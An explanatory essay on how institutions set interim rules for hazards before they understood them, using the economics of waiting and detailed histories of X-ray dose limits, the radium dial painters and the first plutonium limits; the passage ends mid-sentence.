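# How institutions have governed newly discovered phenomena before understanding them

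## What does it mean to buy time for understanding?

Governments, laboratories and professional bodies sometimes have to set rules for something new before anyone can measure how dangerous it is. Such a rule is an interim measure, which its makers intend to revise as they learn more. The usual defence of an interim measure is that it buys time, meaning that it limits a possible harm long enough for findings to arrive that change the rule. A rule does not buy time if it limits harm for decades while nobody learns anything, or if researchers learn a great deal while it protects nobody.

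Institutions had to make this sort of decision about X-rays and radium, recombinant DNA, high-energy particle colliders and gain-of-function research on pathogens. AI developers now face a version of it, because trained models sometimes have abilities that their developers neither intended nor predicted. The older cases are useful mainly because there is a record of what people did and what they learned afterwards.

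### The four cases

Wilhelm Röntgen published his discovery of X-rays in 1895, and Marie and Pierre Curie reported the discovery of radium in 1898. Doctors took up X-rays almost at once. People at first feared the injuries they could see, which were burns, hair loss and damaged eyes. Even the cause of these was disputed, and Lambert recounts in *Radiation* that some physicians blamed static electricity or unusually sensitive patients. Hardly anyone was thinking about cancers that appear years later. Nobody was clearly in charge. A New York journalist campaigned in 1899 for state licensing of X-ray operators, but the early rules came from medical and radiological societies, which could only advise.

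In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, creating "recombinant DNA". Some feared that a modified organism would escape from a laboratory and spread. The researchers, and then the public agencies that funded their work, had to decide how to respond.

Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island and CERN, near Geneva, built accelerators to smash heavy atomic nuclei together at energies no laboratory had reached. A few physicists thought it worth checking whether a collision could set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others thought the idea absurd. The laboratories and their government funders had to decide whether to switch the machines on.

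Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission. In the early 2010s, virologists tried to make highly lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and critics feared that an escaped strain would start a pandemic. The US government, as the main funder, was largely responsible for deciding what to do about the research.

A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups recombinant DNA, colliders and gain-of-function research together. In all three cases, experts knew so little that they disagreed about whether there was a risk at all. Institutions still had unusually strong control, because the hazard arose inside scientific research, where funders review proposals and the people involved mostly know each other. This gave them a point of control that they lacked with X-rays.

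### The kinds of interim measure

Institutions have mostly reached for one of six things, or a mixture of them:

- A pause, or moratorium, is an agreed or ordered stop to a defined class of work, for a set or open period.
- Containment lets the work go on behind barriers. These may be physical (sealed rooms, controlled airflow, restricted access) or biological (organisms that cannot survive outside the laboratory).
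- An exposure limit is a ceiling on how much of the hazard a person may receive, set before anyone knows the full effects. An American physicist proposed one in 1925: per month, a hundredth of the X-ray dose that reddens skin.
- A registry is a lasting record of who received an exposure or what work took place, so that researchers can trace effects later.
- A prior safety argument is a reasoned case, made before an experiment runs, that the feared outcome cannot happen or is negligibly likely.
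- A funding condition ties money to obeying a rule. It binds only those who take the money, though *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits public agencies with a good deal of influence over privately funded work too.

These measures serve different purposes. A pause limits harm but produces no findings by itself, whereas a registry produces findings without protecting anyone at the time. Any of the six can include an exit rule, a condition stated in advance under which the measure ends or relaxes. Without one, an interim measure can easily become permanent even though nobody has decided to keep it.

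### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have reshaped the design and use of cars, but it had no way of foreseeing smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that change is expensive.

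Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can spot a mistake quickly and undo it at small cost. He did not think better forecasting would help. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objected that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and the right amount to spend depends on how bad and how frequent the mistakes will be, which nobody knows at the start. Few people in 1908, for example, would have paid to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy concluded that some ability to predict is still necessary. That seems right as a criticism of correctability as a rule for all technology, but it has less force against small provisions such as an expiry date or a scheduled review, which cost little compared with redesigning a transport system.

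The dilemma also applies less widely than it seems to. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation and nuclear power, where nobody could fully calculate the risks in advance, but a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. (The article judges nuclear power favourably but acknowledges that others dispute this.) It counts artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology among the harder cases because each name covers many different activities, so a rule for the whole category tends to be poorly targeted.

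An interim measure is an attempt to prolong the early period, when control is still easy, until people understand what they are controlling. But by Collingridge's own reasoning, people learn what a technology does largely by using it, so a rule that stops the use may also stop the learning.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a way of putting this into numbers. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when it makes sense to put off a step that nobody can take back, such as building on a wild tract of land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a stripped-down version with two periods. Development in the first period is permanent. Between the periods, the planner finds out what development and preservation are really worth. Someone who commits at the start has to pick whichever option is better on average. Someone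 who waits can pick whichever option turns out to be better. The gain from being able to learn first is therefore

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This quantity is never negative, since choosing after seeing the answer cannot be worse on average than choosing before. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value.

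The case for buying time does not rule out irreversible steps. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original paper's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way".

Take a project worth +10 if it is safe and −200 if it is harmful, with a 4% chance of harm. Going ahead now is worth

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6

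so someone forced to choose today should go ahead, narrowly. Now suppose that waiting a year costs 2. If the year settles the question, the project proceeds only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.96 × 10 − 2 = 7.6. If the year teaches nothing, the choice at the end of it is the same gamble as before, minus the cost of the delay: 1.6 − 2 = −0.4. Let q be the chance that the year settles the question. Then waiting is worth

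7.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = 8q − 0.4

which beats 1.6 only when q is more than one in four.

The 8 in that formula is the expected loss that knowledge would avoid (4% of 200), so the condition is that q times 8 must exceed the cost of waiting. If the delay cost 4, the chance of an answer would have to be above 50%. If it cost more than 8, no research programme could justify it. A pause without research has a cost but no benefit, because q is then zero and everyone takes the same gamble a year later. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point, that delay gains nothing where ignorance cannot be resolved.

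The example is tidier than any real case, most obviously in treating the 4% probability as known. At a little under 5%, the project would no longer be worth doing without further knowledge, and nobody facing a new hazard can tell 4% from 5%. Collingridge rejected calculations of this kind for that reason. The reply in the OECD chapter is that waiting may reveal the probabilities too. That is fair, but it leaves open how long to wait. Expecting an answer within a year is also optimistic. According to Doll (1995), in *Hazards of ionising radiation*, scientists did not begin to quantify the radiation risk to humans until half a century after Röntgen discovered X-rays. In the example, a pause costs 2 a year and would stop being worthwhile after four years, even if an answer were certain to come.

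The calculation also assumes that nobody else runs the project during the year, and that waiting costs a known, modest amount. But delay can itself do permanent damage. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where putting off a decision about emissions lets the warming continue.

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where the information comes from outside the project, from dependent learning, where only the project itself can supply it. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without felling it, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California. Arrow and Fisher's result holds for independent learning. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing at least some of the work, and the decision then depends largely on how little work is enough. A few exploratory wells may answer the question without developing a whole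 oil field.

A pause makes sense when researchers can answer the question that prompted it without doing the work they have stopped. When they can't, containment lets them learn by doing a little of the work where a mistake should stay small. For a hazard already in general use, an exposure limit combined with a registry does something similar, but the evidence comes from people who have been the test subjects.

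### Planned adaptation and the four tests

Even when findings arrive, someone has to act on them. Planned adaptation means scheduling a rule's revision in advance and arranging for the evidence that the revision will need. The term comes from *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), which examined 32 US initiatives that were supposed to revisit existing rules. Only five qualified as planned adaptation. More than half failed the first check, including some promised review cycles that could not be confirmed to have ever happened. A few agencies had been "changing without learning", dropping or altering rules without seriously trying to find out what the rules had done. Others had been "learning without changing". The highway safety agency, for example, produced a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to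 adjust a rule.

The best of the five was the US air-quality standard for fine particles. The law requires a new scientific review every five years, though the reviews often run late, and Congress paid for extra research to inform the coming reviews. The standard moved from total airborne dust and smoke to particles under 10 micrometres across, and then to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles to illness. McCray and colleagues think the schedule encouraged the research, because few people will fund studies of a question that officials regard as closed. They also found that agencies have good reasons to dislike the practice, partly because it is harder to make a company comply with a rule that may soon be relaxed.

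The idea is older than its name. In the notice *X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee* (1921), a new British committee promised to advise on protecting workers and to collect data on the effects of radiation. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) described a version for medicines, in which regulators approve a drug early for a limited group of patients and then adjust the licence using registries and health records. The conference where Oye spoke also considered driverless cars and synthetic biology (summarised in IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, 2018).

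Put together, the economics and the survey of regulation suggest four tests for any interim measure:

1. Did the measure hold the possible harm down while it lasted?
2. Did findings that bear on the decision arrive in that time?
3. Did the rule change because of them?
4. Would the same have happened without the measure?

The first is mostly about whether people obeyed the rule and whether the work moved to a laboratory or country outside it. The second is q in the worked example, judged in hindsight, and it excludes findings that are interesting but would not have changed anyone's choice. The third detects the two failures that McCray and colleagues identified. Rules also change because people get tired of them or lobby against them, so a relaxed rule is not in itself evidence of learning, though a tightened one can be.

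The fourth test is the hardest to apply and often has no firm answer. McCray and colleagues raise it about their own best case, asking whether the particle standard would have changed as readily or as fast without the compulsory reviews. Sometimes the case can be compared with a country that had no such rule, or with research already under way when the rule came in.

These four cases can show how a measure worked or failed in particular conditions, but we cannot use them to estimate how often pauses or other measures succeed. Each case is well known because somebody raised an alarm and an institution responded. The set therefore leaves out hazards that nobody noticed and alarms that everybody ignored.

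The absence of a disaster also does not show that a rule prevented one. In the worked example, going ahead blindly ends well 96 times in 100, and three separate gambles of that kind would all end well about 88% of the time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open the possibility that the risk assessments for recombinant DNA and the colliders were a kind of ceremony and that humanity was lucky. Radiation, by contrast, caused enough injuries for doctors to count, so historians can compare what the rules required with what happened to the people working under them.

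## Did early limits on X-ray exposure protect anyone?

X-rays injured people within three months of their discovery. Early in 1896 an experimenter gave himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head, and a month later Thomas Edison complained that his eyes were sore and red. By the end of the first year, many people who worked with X-ray tubes had burned hands. Edison's assistant, Clarence Dally, developed severe burns, lost an arm and died in 1904.

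There was good evidence early on that the rays were causing the injuries. Doll describes a case, in print by 1897, of a man who spent two hours a day with his abdomen in the beam and suffered pain and diarrhoea. The symptoms cleared up during a fortnight in the country, came back when he resumed his experiments, and stopped when he shielded himself with lead. But others continued to propose different causes, including ozone, ultraviolet light, platinum particles from the tube and chemicals in the fluorescent screen. Silvanus Thompson, the first president of Britain's Röntgen Society, thought that electric charges might be responsible. The disagreement affected which precautions people would take, since someone who blamed ozone would open a window rather than buy lead. It lasted until 1900, when Kienböck's experiments on rats convinced people that the rays did the damage.

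William Rollins, a Boston dentist who had also trained in medicine, confirmed Kienböck's result in 1901. According to Lambert, he published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use the smallest exposure they could. He recommended shielding the tube and narrowing the beam, and his animal experiments suggested that X-rays could harm a foetus. To test the shielding, he proposed putting a photographic plate outside it and running the tube for seven minutes. The shielding was good enough if the plate had not fogged.

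The test could be used before there was a unit of radiation or a theory of injury. Its weakness is that the sensitivity of a photographic plate has no particular connection with what harms a person. Doctors also often ignored Rollins. For example, he warned against X-raying pregnant women's pelvises, but doctors were still doing it in the 1950s.

### Why the rules came so late

By 1902 doctors were reporting skin cancers on hands that already had chronic X-ray dermatitis. In 1936 the German Röntgen Society put up a monument naming 169 people who had died from their work with radiation, and a later supplement brought the total to 360. The original list gave a cause of death for 130 people, 96 of whom had died of skin cancer. Most of the cancers then linked to X-rays had therefore developed from visible damage, and it was natural to assume that preventing the damage would prevent the cancer.

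The German society published rules in 1913, and Britain's Röntgen Society followed in 1915, nearly twenty years after the first burns. Disagreement over what caused the burns explains a few years of the delay, and enthusiasm for a tool that helped patients probably explains more. Hospitals also had no agreed unit of X-ray exposure until 1928, so nobody could set a limit that another hospital could check.

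During the First World War, British hospitals needed more X-ray equipment for the wounded and had to recruit many new operators. There was also concern about "electrotherapists" and other unqualified people, according to slides on the history of radiation protection from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Few people seem to have heeded the 1915 advice, which called for an experienced medical practitioner, an enclosed tube and tests of the shields on sale. It also called for operators to stop using their own hands to check the quality of the beam, a habit that a German radiologist had called dangerous in 1903.

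In March 1921 the well-known British radiologist Ironside Bruce died, and newspapers began to ask whether X-ray tubes had enough shielding. The Röntgen Society complained about the coverage. That year a group of British scientists set up the X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee, which extended the 1915 advice to cover radium and added maximum working hours and compulsory leisure. In 1928 an international congress in Stockholm adopted the committee's recommendations with minor changes and created an international committee to maintain them.

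Lauriston Taylor, a physicist who chaired the equivalent American committee for almost half a century, later called the radiologists' turn to control "almost an act of desperation", because they thought they might otherwise have to give up X-rays altogether (*X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964*, National Bureau of Standards, 1981). So the people writing the rules were also the people at risk. They had a strong interest in making the work survivable, but less reason to look for harms that would make it unacceptable.

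Exposure could have been measured much earlier, even without a unit. In 1922 doctors from the US Public Health Service began studying the staff who handled radium at the Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. They put dental X-ray film on different parts of the workers' bodies, quickly found that the forehead was receiving a large dose, and immediately introduced measures to reduce it (Coursey 2022, *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*). The study covered 12 people, only five of them for the full 18 months, so it could not have detected a rare disease, but it was a cheap way to find where the protection was failing.

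### Mutscheller's tolerance dose

In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a "tolerance dose", an amount that a worker could receive regularly without harm. Inkret, Meinhold and Taschner (1995), in *Protection Standards*, describe how he arrived at it:

1. He went to X-ray rooms with shielding and worked out how much radiation the staff received.
2. He expressed this as a fraction of the "skin erythema dose", the amount that reddens skin. It came to roughly a tenth of that dose per month.
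3. None of the staff showed any sign of radiation injury, so he concluded that the level was acceptable.
4. He divided it by ten for safety, which left one hundredth of the skin erythema dose per month.

Reddened skin is a poor measure of radiation exposure because the result depends on the patient's complexion, the type of rays and the observer's eyesight. Lambert puts Mutscheller's limit at very roughly 700 millisieverts (70 rem) a year. The limit for workers is now 20 millisieverts a year, about 35 times lower.

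Even so, the limit was strict enough to matter. Inkret and colleagues estimate that an X-ray therapy technician of the period received about 0.006 rad a minute over the body. (For X-rays, a rad, a rem and a roentgen are roughly equal.) Mutscheller's monthly allowance was a little under 6 rem, which the technician would have used up in about 16 hours of exposure. Anyone who ran a machine for more than 40 minutes each working day would have needed better shielding or shorter shifts.

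The third step is weak because Mutscheller was looking at people who were well at the time. The cancers that doctors later traced to radiotherapy mostly appeared 20 to 40 years after treatment, and in 1925 X-rays had been known for only 30 years. Inherited damage would appear only in the workers' descendants. Even if all the deaths happened immediately, a hazard that kills 3% of the people exposed to it would have about a 5% chance (0.97 to the power of 100) of killing no one in a group of 100 workers, and a smaller risk could easily go unnoticed.

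The safety factor of ten also depended on the assumption that radiation does nothing below some threshold dose. If that is true, dividing by ten may well bring everyone under the threshold, but if harm is proportional to dose, a tenth of the harm remains. In the same year, Rolf Sievert, a Swedish physicist, independently suggested a limit of a tenth of the skin erythema dose per year, which is within 20% of Mutscheller's. Both men assumed a threshold, so their agreement was not evidence for one. Even without a threshold, the factor of ten gave workers some protection against cancers that Mutscheller was not thinking about.

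### How the numbers came down

Once the roentgen existed as a unit, committees could publish a numerical limit. The international committee chose 0.2 roentgen a day in 1934, according to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*. Doll gives the limit as 1 rad a week, which is equivalent over a five-day week. Over a year, that is about 50 roentgens, somewhat below Mutscheller's 70. The limit looks more like his estimate, converted into the new unit and rounded, than a response to new evidence.

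Accounts differ over when the American limit of 0.1 roentgen a day appeared and who was responsible for it, but the official handbooks narrow this down. The National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1931) contains no dose limit. The physician in charge was to look for leaks with a fluorescent screen in the dark, and to have each worker wear a piece of dental film for 15 working days at least every four months. The 1936 edition of *X-Ray Protection*, which replaced it, gives a tolerance dose of 0.1 roentgen a day. Taylor's Advisory Committee on X-ray and Radium Protection, which became the National Committee on Radiation Protection after the war, was responsible for both editions. Its members may have agreed on the number before they printed it in the X-ray rules.

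The handbooks suggest that halving the international limit, to 0.1, was not a general tightening of the rules. The lower figure appears only in the rules for a new class of very powerful machines, above 225 kilovolts, for which the committee admitted it lacked detailed information. Both editions recommend the same thickness of lead for ordinary machines. The committee called the limit "provisional", expected to revise that part of the rules often, and asked anyone with experimental knowledge to send it in. This fits the idea of an interim measure quite well. But the committee set no date for a review, and the limit stayed in place through the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project used it while building the atomic bomb.

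The committee attributed the new edition to rapid advances in X-ray equipment and cited no biological finding for the number. Two of its members represented manufacturers, including William Coolidge of General Electric, who had invented the modern X-ray tube. Taylor (1980) later acknowledged that standards were a compromise and that "the needs of practice" usually dictated them.

Evidence against the threshold had been available since 1927, when Hermann Muller, a geneticist at the University of Texas, reported that X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies in roughly direct proportion to the dose. *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* (Klos and Rentetzi, 2026) describes his argument that any exposure could cause heritable mutations in people. Doll writes that nobody questioned whether this applied to humans. Yet the 0.2 and 0.1 limits, both set after Muller's paper, were tolerance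 doses. The experts thought that protecting the reproductive organs would keep inherited damage negligible, and that cancer was a separate matter they had already dealt with by preventing visible injuries.

The evidence on cancer took longer to emerge. In 1931 a French doctor reported that he had seen five radiologists with myeloid leukaemia, and only one other doctor with it over the same period. This suggested a link, but it could easily have been chance. In 1944 March made a more reliable comparison by matching the membership list of the American Roentgen Ray Society with death notices in medical journals. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of the 173 deaths with a known cause, against 0.44% of more than 50,000 deaths among other doctors. That is about eight deaths where fewer than one would have been expected. March's conclusion was very cautious, even though another researcher had already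 produced leukaemia in animals with radiation.

At a meeting in Canada in 1949, radiation experts accepted that there might be some risk at any level of exposure and that doses should be "as low as practicable". In 1954 the American committee replaced the tolerance dose, an amount that the body can supposedly take without harm, with a "maximum permissible dose", which carries a risk that somebody has judged acceptable. The committee also worked on the assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose, with no threshold. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi (2025) point out in *Lauriston Taylor* that Taylor had reservations. He was later sceptical of claims that small doses had injured people.

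Muller's and March's findings both supported the new position, but mutation seems to have mattered more at first. Around 1950 most specialists still thought that cancer came from gross damage to tissue, and as late as 1960 some distinguished ones resisted the idea that mutations caused it. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power had also made the effects of small doses more important, because far more people might now receive them.

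Inherited damage turned out to be a smaller problem than cancer. Researchers spent 40 years comparing the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors with other children and found no statistically significant effect on any of eight indicators of genetic damage. Cancer among the survivors themselves became the main evidence for lower limits. The committees were right to drop the threshold, but they did so partly because of a danger they had overestimated.

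### What happened to British radiologists

British radiological societies kept lists of their members, so researchers could find out how those members had died. In *100 years of observation on British radiologists* (2001), Berrington and colleagues tracked people who had joined between 1897 and 1979 until the start of 1997. They divided the number of cancer deaths by the number expected from the death rates of all doctors, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Doll's lecture *Mortality of british radiologists* (2005) puts the group at 2,698 men, of whom the researchers lost track of only 27. Of the group, 1,198 had died by 1997, 228 of them from cancer.

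Radiologists who started before 1921 had significantly more cancer deaths than expected, mainly from cancers of the skin and pancreas and possibly from leukaemia, according to the summary in *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists*. The excess appears to have disappeared among those who started after 1920, whose ratio of observed to expected cancer deaths was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.21).

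But the risk rose with the time since a radiologist had joined, and after more than 40 years the ratio was 1.41 (1.03 to 1.90). Berrington and colleagues think this increase is probably a long-term effect of radiation on people who joined between 1921 and 1954. Those who joined after 1954 had no excess risk, although they had been followed for less time.

| Started work | Protection at the time | Cancer deaths compared with other doctors |
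|---|---|---|
| Before 1921 | Advice that few people followed | Clear excess |
| 1921–1934 | Shielding and shorter hours, but no official dose limit for most of the period | Excess, appearing late |
| 1935–1954 | About 1 roentgen a week for most of the period | Excess, appearing late |
| From 1955 | Lower limits | No excess found |

The comparison may overstate how much the early rules helped. Doll notes that radiologists have smoked less than other doctors since at least 1951, so they should have had fewer cancers anyway. He found that radiologists who started after 1920 had higher death rates from cancers unrelated to smoking than doctors in general. But there was no sign that radiation had shortened their lives in other ways. Smith and Doll had found in 1981 that British radiologists, even those who started before 1921, died less often from causes other than cancer than their medical colleagues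 did.

A more difficult objection is that X-ray equipment was improving anyway. With some early tubes, a single exposure could take more than an hour. Coolidge introduced his hot-cathode tube in 1913, and Lambert credits it with an enormous reduction in doses to patients and staff. A radiologist who started in 1925 had both the new rules and better machines, and the mortality figures cannot separate their effects. Individual doses are unknown, and no group of British radiologists had the new tubes without the rules.

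The American evidence does not settle the question either. ecancer's *Radiologists do not face elevated risk of radiation related mortality* reports that American radiologists who joined the profession between 1920 and 1939 had raised death rates from leukaemia and lymphoma, while those who graduated after 1940 had no increased risk from radiation. The researchers attributed the difference to falling doses, which is surely correct but does not explain why the doses fell. American radiologists had protection committees from 1920, so they cannot serve as a comparison group without rules.

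Rules and equipment were partly linked causes, though. Britain's National Physical Laboratory began inspecting X-ray installations in 1921, and the American Bureau of Standards started a voluntary programme in 1927. The 1931 American handbook required manufacturers to mark their shielding with its equivalent thickness in lead, so that hospitals could see how much protection they were buying. Better tubes also created new dangers, because they made X-rays easier to use and more common. The NRC's slides list the Coolidge tube among the reasons Britain needed new rules in 1921.

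### How the limits do on the four tests

The early rules reduced the harm they were meant to prevent. Doll judged that the precautions introduced in the early 1920s were adequate to eliminate acute injuries. They gave less protection against cancer, and that protection was mostly incidental, because the measures that prevented burns also reduced the total dose. The dose limits were for staff, but far more people were exposed. Beauty shops used X-rays to remove unwanted hair in the 1930s and 1940s, and shoe shops used them to fit children's shoes into the 1950s. Britain had no general legal controls until 1961. In the late 1950s the epidemiologist Alice Stewart found a link between X-rays in pregnancy and childhood leukaemia, and these examinations were later estimated to have caused about 75 cases of childhood cancer a year in Britain.

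Researchers made important findings while the limits were in force, but the limits contributed little to them. Muller worked on flies, and March used a membership list compiled for another purpose. The 1931 American handbook advised hospitals to keep permanent records of workers' blood tests, which could have started a registry, but it did not require them to. X-rays, unlike the radium in the bones of the women who painted luminous watch dials, leave nothing behind that a doctor can measure decades later, so without dose records nobody could reconstruct how much each person had received.

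The rule eventually changed because of the findings, but 22 years passed between Muller's fruit fly experiments and the meeting in Canada, and the American committee took another five to abandon the tolerance dose. The delay was partly institutional. Before the war, the international committee met only every three years, alongside the radiology congress, and nothing required it to reconsider the threshold when new evidence appeared.

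Shielding, shorter hours and inspection probably saved lives in the 1920s, even if much of the improvement came from better tubes. There is less reason to think that numerical dose limits did. The 1936 handbook added a dose limit but required no extra lead in the walls of an ordinary X-ray room, and radiologists who started work under the tolerance dose still had more cancers than expected 40 years later.

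## What was learned by tracing people who had swallowed radium?

Some of the radium that people swallow stays in their bones, so researchers could compare each person's injuries with the dose they had received. They were never able to do this for the early X-ray workers. Most of the evidence came from women who painted luminous dials, and nobody studied them until they fell ill.

In 1913 Sabin von Sochocky, a New York doctor, began selling watches that glowed in the dark. Their paint contained radium and zinc sulphide, which gives off light when radiation strikes it. According to Coursey, the company von Sochocky helped to found, later called the US Radium Corporation, had as many as 250 young women painting dials in Orange, New Jersey, during the First World War. Some were only 15. The numerals were tiny, so the women drew their brushes between their lips to keep a fine point, and swallowed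 a little paint each time.

People who handled radium professionally knew that large amounts could burn them from outside the body, but radium taken internally had a reputation as a medicine. The American Medical Association approved radium solutions for internal use in 1914 and withdrew its approval only in 1932. R.E. Rowland, who directed much of the later research, describes the trade in a history that Argonne National Laboratory published in 1994. One brand of radium water apparently sold 400,000 bottles in about five years.

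Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium, so the body builds some of it into bone. There it emits alpha particles, which travel less than a tenth of a millimetre through tissue. Alpha particles from outside the body can't get through the skin, but those from radium in bone hit the surrounding living cells continuously for years.

### The first deaths

In early 1924 a dental firm told US Radium that some of the radium company's employees seemed to have phosphorus poisoning. US Radium sterilised the brushes and told the painters to stop shaping them with their lips. It also hired Cecil Drinker, a Harvard industrial health specialist, who reported that June that he suspected radium and could find no other cause. Drinker and his colleagues wanted to publish, but the company asked them to wait because of litigation, and their paper did not appear until 1925.

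By then the company had turned to Frederick Flinn of Columbia University. Flinn went to a factory where painters pointed their brushes with cloths, collected a week's worth of the cloths and measured the paint on them. He calculated that a painter using her lips could swallow half a gram of paint a day. But he concluded in 1926 that there was no industrial hazard, while noting that five painters from Orange had died of causes nobody could determine.

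Flinn changed his mind after a painter at a Connecticut clock company tripped and broke her thigh bone without falling. She had about 100 micrograms of radium in her body and died in 1927. The company was slower to accept the evidence. In a June 1928 letter, its president still called Flinn's original work the most thorough study of the subject and suggested that many of the sick women had been unfit when they were hired.

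The letter did not mention Harrison Martland, the county's chief medical examiner, who had settled the main question three years earlier. In June 1925 Martland performed an autopsy on the company's chemist and found radium in several organs. He then examined Sarah Maillefer, a dial painter who was seriously ill. He held an electroscope, which contains a strip of charged gold leaf that sinks faster when radiation is present, above her chest to detect gamma rays. He also tested her breath for radon, the radioactive gas that radium produces. She died two days later, and he reduced samples of her bones to ash and measured their radiation.

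Martland and his colleagues described three people in their first major paper. One was dead, one was ill and one was healthy, but all three were radioactive. The healthy case was especially important because it meant a doctor could find the radium before it caused symptoms.

He was wrong about some details. For example, he thought jaws decayed because paint particles had lodged in the gums and stimulated bacteria, when the cause was radium in the bone. But he did not need the correct mechanism to see that people should stop putting the brushes in their mouths. By 1931 he had found bone cancer in five of 18 workers from Orange who had died, far too many to be a coincidence for such a rare disease.

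### Measuring radium in a living person

Detecting radium in the body was easier than measuring it. When five painters sued US Radium, their expert, Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had trained at the Bureau of Standards, tested their breath in 1927. She found that the leaf of her electroscope moved at least twice as fast as normal. In court, the company's lawyer kept asking her how much radium there was, which the test couldn't show, and argued that the amount must be insignificant.

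The company's own test in April 1928 detected no radioactivity in the women. Coursey explains that Flinn had held the electroscope two or three feet away from them, with a table partly in the way, and the signal was too weak to notice at that distance. The company settled that June without admitting liability. In November it had the women tested again with the help of Gioacchino Failla, a hospital physicist, who concluded that all five were radioactive.

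The Bureau of Standards kept the national radium standard, a sample of known weight that Marie Curie and two colleagues had certified. Anyone measuring radium with an electroscope needed such a sample to convert the movement of the gold leaf into a quantity of radium. Although the Bureau had no responsibility for workers' health, its staff calibrated the instruments for a Public Health Service survey of dial painters in 1929 and 1930. Failla put tubes containing a known amount of radon into a corpse and sat the corpse in front of the electroscope to allow for the shape of the body.

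The survey found up to 11.3 micrograms of radium in people who had started work before 1927, and up to 3.5 in those who had started later. So workers were still taking in radium after employers had begun to discourage them from pointing brushes with their lips. Individual measurements had a probable error of 0.3 micrograms, too large to check people against the limit that experts later chose.

Robley Evans, a young physicist who moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1934, made measurements of radium in the body much more reliable. Radium decays into radon gas at a known rate. The person breathes out some of the gas, and the rest decays inside the body into products that emit gamma rays. Evans measured both parts and added them to get the total radium. He measured the gamma rays with a Geiger counter, having the person lie in a curve so that every part of the body was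 about a metre from it. One woman who had painted dials from 1922 to 1929 still had 9.7 ± 0.5 micrograms of radium in her body seven years later.

### The limit of 1941

As the United States prepared for war, the navy wanted luminous instruments and pressed the Bureau to write safety rules. The Bureau set up a committee of nine, which included Evans, Martland, Failla and Flinn. It had reliable measurements for 27 people, most of whom had carried radium for many years. (A microgram of radium has an activity of one microcurie, so the two units are interchangeable here.)

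| Radium left in the body | People | With symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 microcurie or less | 7 | 0 |
| 1.2 to 23 microcuries | 20 | 20 |

The committee set the limit at 0.1 microcurie, a fifth of the highest amount found in a healthy person. Its members agreed on a level they would be comfortable with if their own wives and daughters were the workers, but they left this reasoning out of the published guidance. The limit appeared in the National Bureau of Standards' *Safe handling of radioactive luminous compound* (1941).

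Seven healthy people are very weak evidence of safety. If a body content of 0.5 microcurie injured a third of the people who had it, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.67⁷) that all seven would be well. The committee also could not rule out later cancers. Doctors eventually found a malignant tumour in someone with only 0.45 microcurie, within the range that had seemed harmless.

The limit held up mainly because the committee had built in a much larger margin than a factor of five. The 27 people had only a small remnant of the radium they had once absorbed. In 1955 Argonne scientists worked out how fast the body loses it, using patients at an Illinois mental hospital whom doctors had injected with known amounts in 1931. The fraction left after t days was roughly

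0.54 × t^−0.52

which comes to 2.5% after one year and 0.5% after 20. Someone with 0.5 microcurie left after 20 years would therefore have absorbed about 95 microcuries. But the committee applied its limit to the amount in the body at any time, including the day after exposure. Argonne National Laboratory's history puts the resulting safety factor at between ten and a hundred.

This also means that a low reading late in life is not reassuring. One man drank radium water as a child because his father, a doctor, gave it to the family as a tonic. More than 50 years later, when his body contained less than 0.03 microcurie of radium, he developed a cancer in the bone behind the ear.

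Better measurement probably made the limit stricter as well. In 1936 a German scientist, working from fewer cases and with cruder methods, had suggested that 1 or even 10 micrograms might be safe. Ten micrograms was well inside the range where everyone Evans had measured was ill.

### From radium to plutonium

The Manhattan Project soon needed a limit for plutonium, which nobody had been exposed to before. Like radium, plutonium settles in bone and emits alpha particles, so the project's scientists could start from the radium limit and adjust it. Weight for weight, plutonium-239 emits only about a fifteenth as many alpha particles, because its half-life is about 24,000 years and radium's is 1,600. Radium also produces radon and other substances that emit further alpha particles inside the body. The project therefore first allowed workers 5 micrograms of plutonium, 50 times the radium limit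 by weight. It cut this to 1 microgram in 1945, after animal experiments suggested that plutonium did more damage than its radiation alone would explain.

Animal experiments could not have supplied the limit by themselves. In 1944 Evans and his colleagues reported that rats needed 150 times as much radium as people, relative to body weight, to develop the same chronic symptoms. A limit copied directly from rats would have been disastrous. Evans later proposed using animals only to compare two substances:

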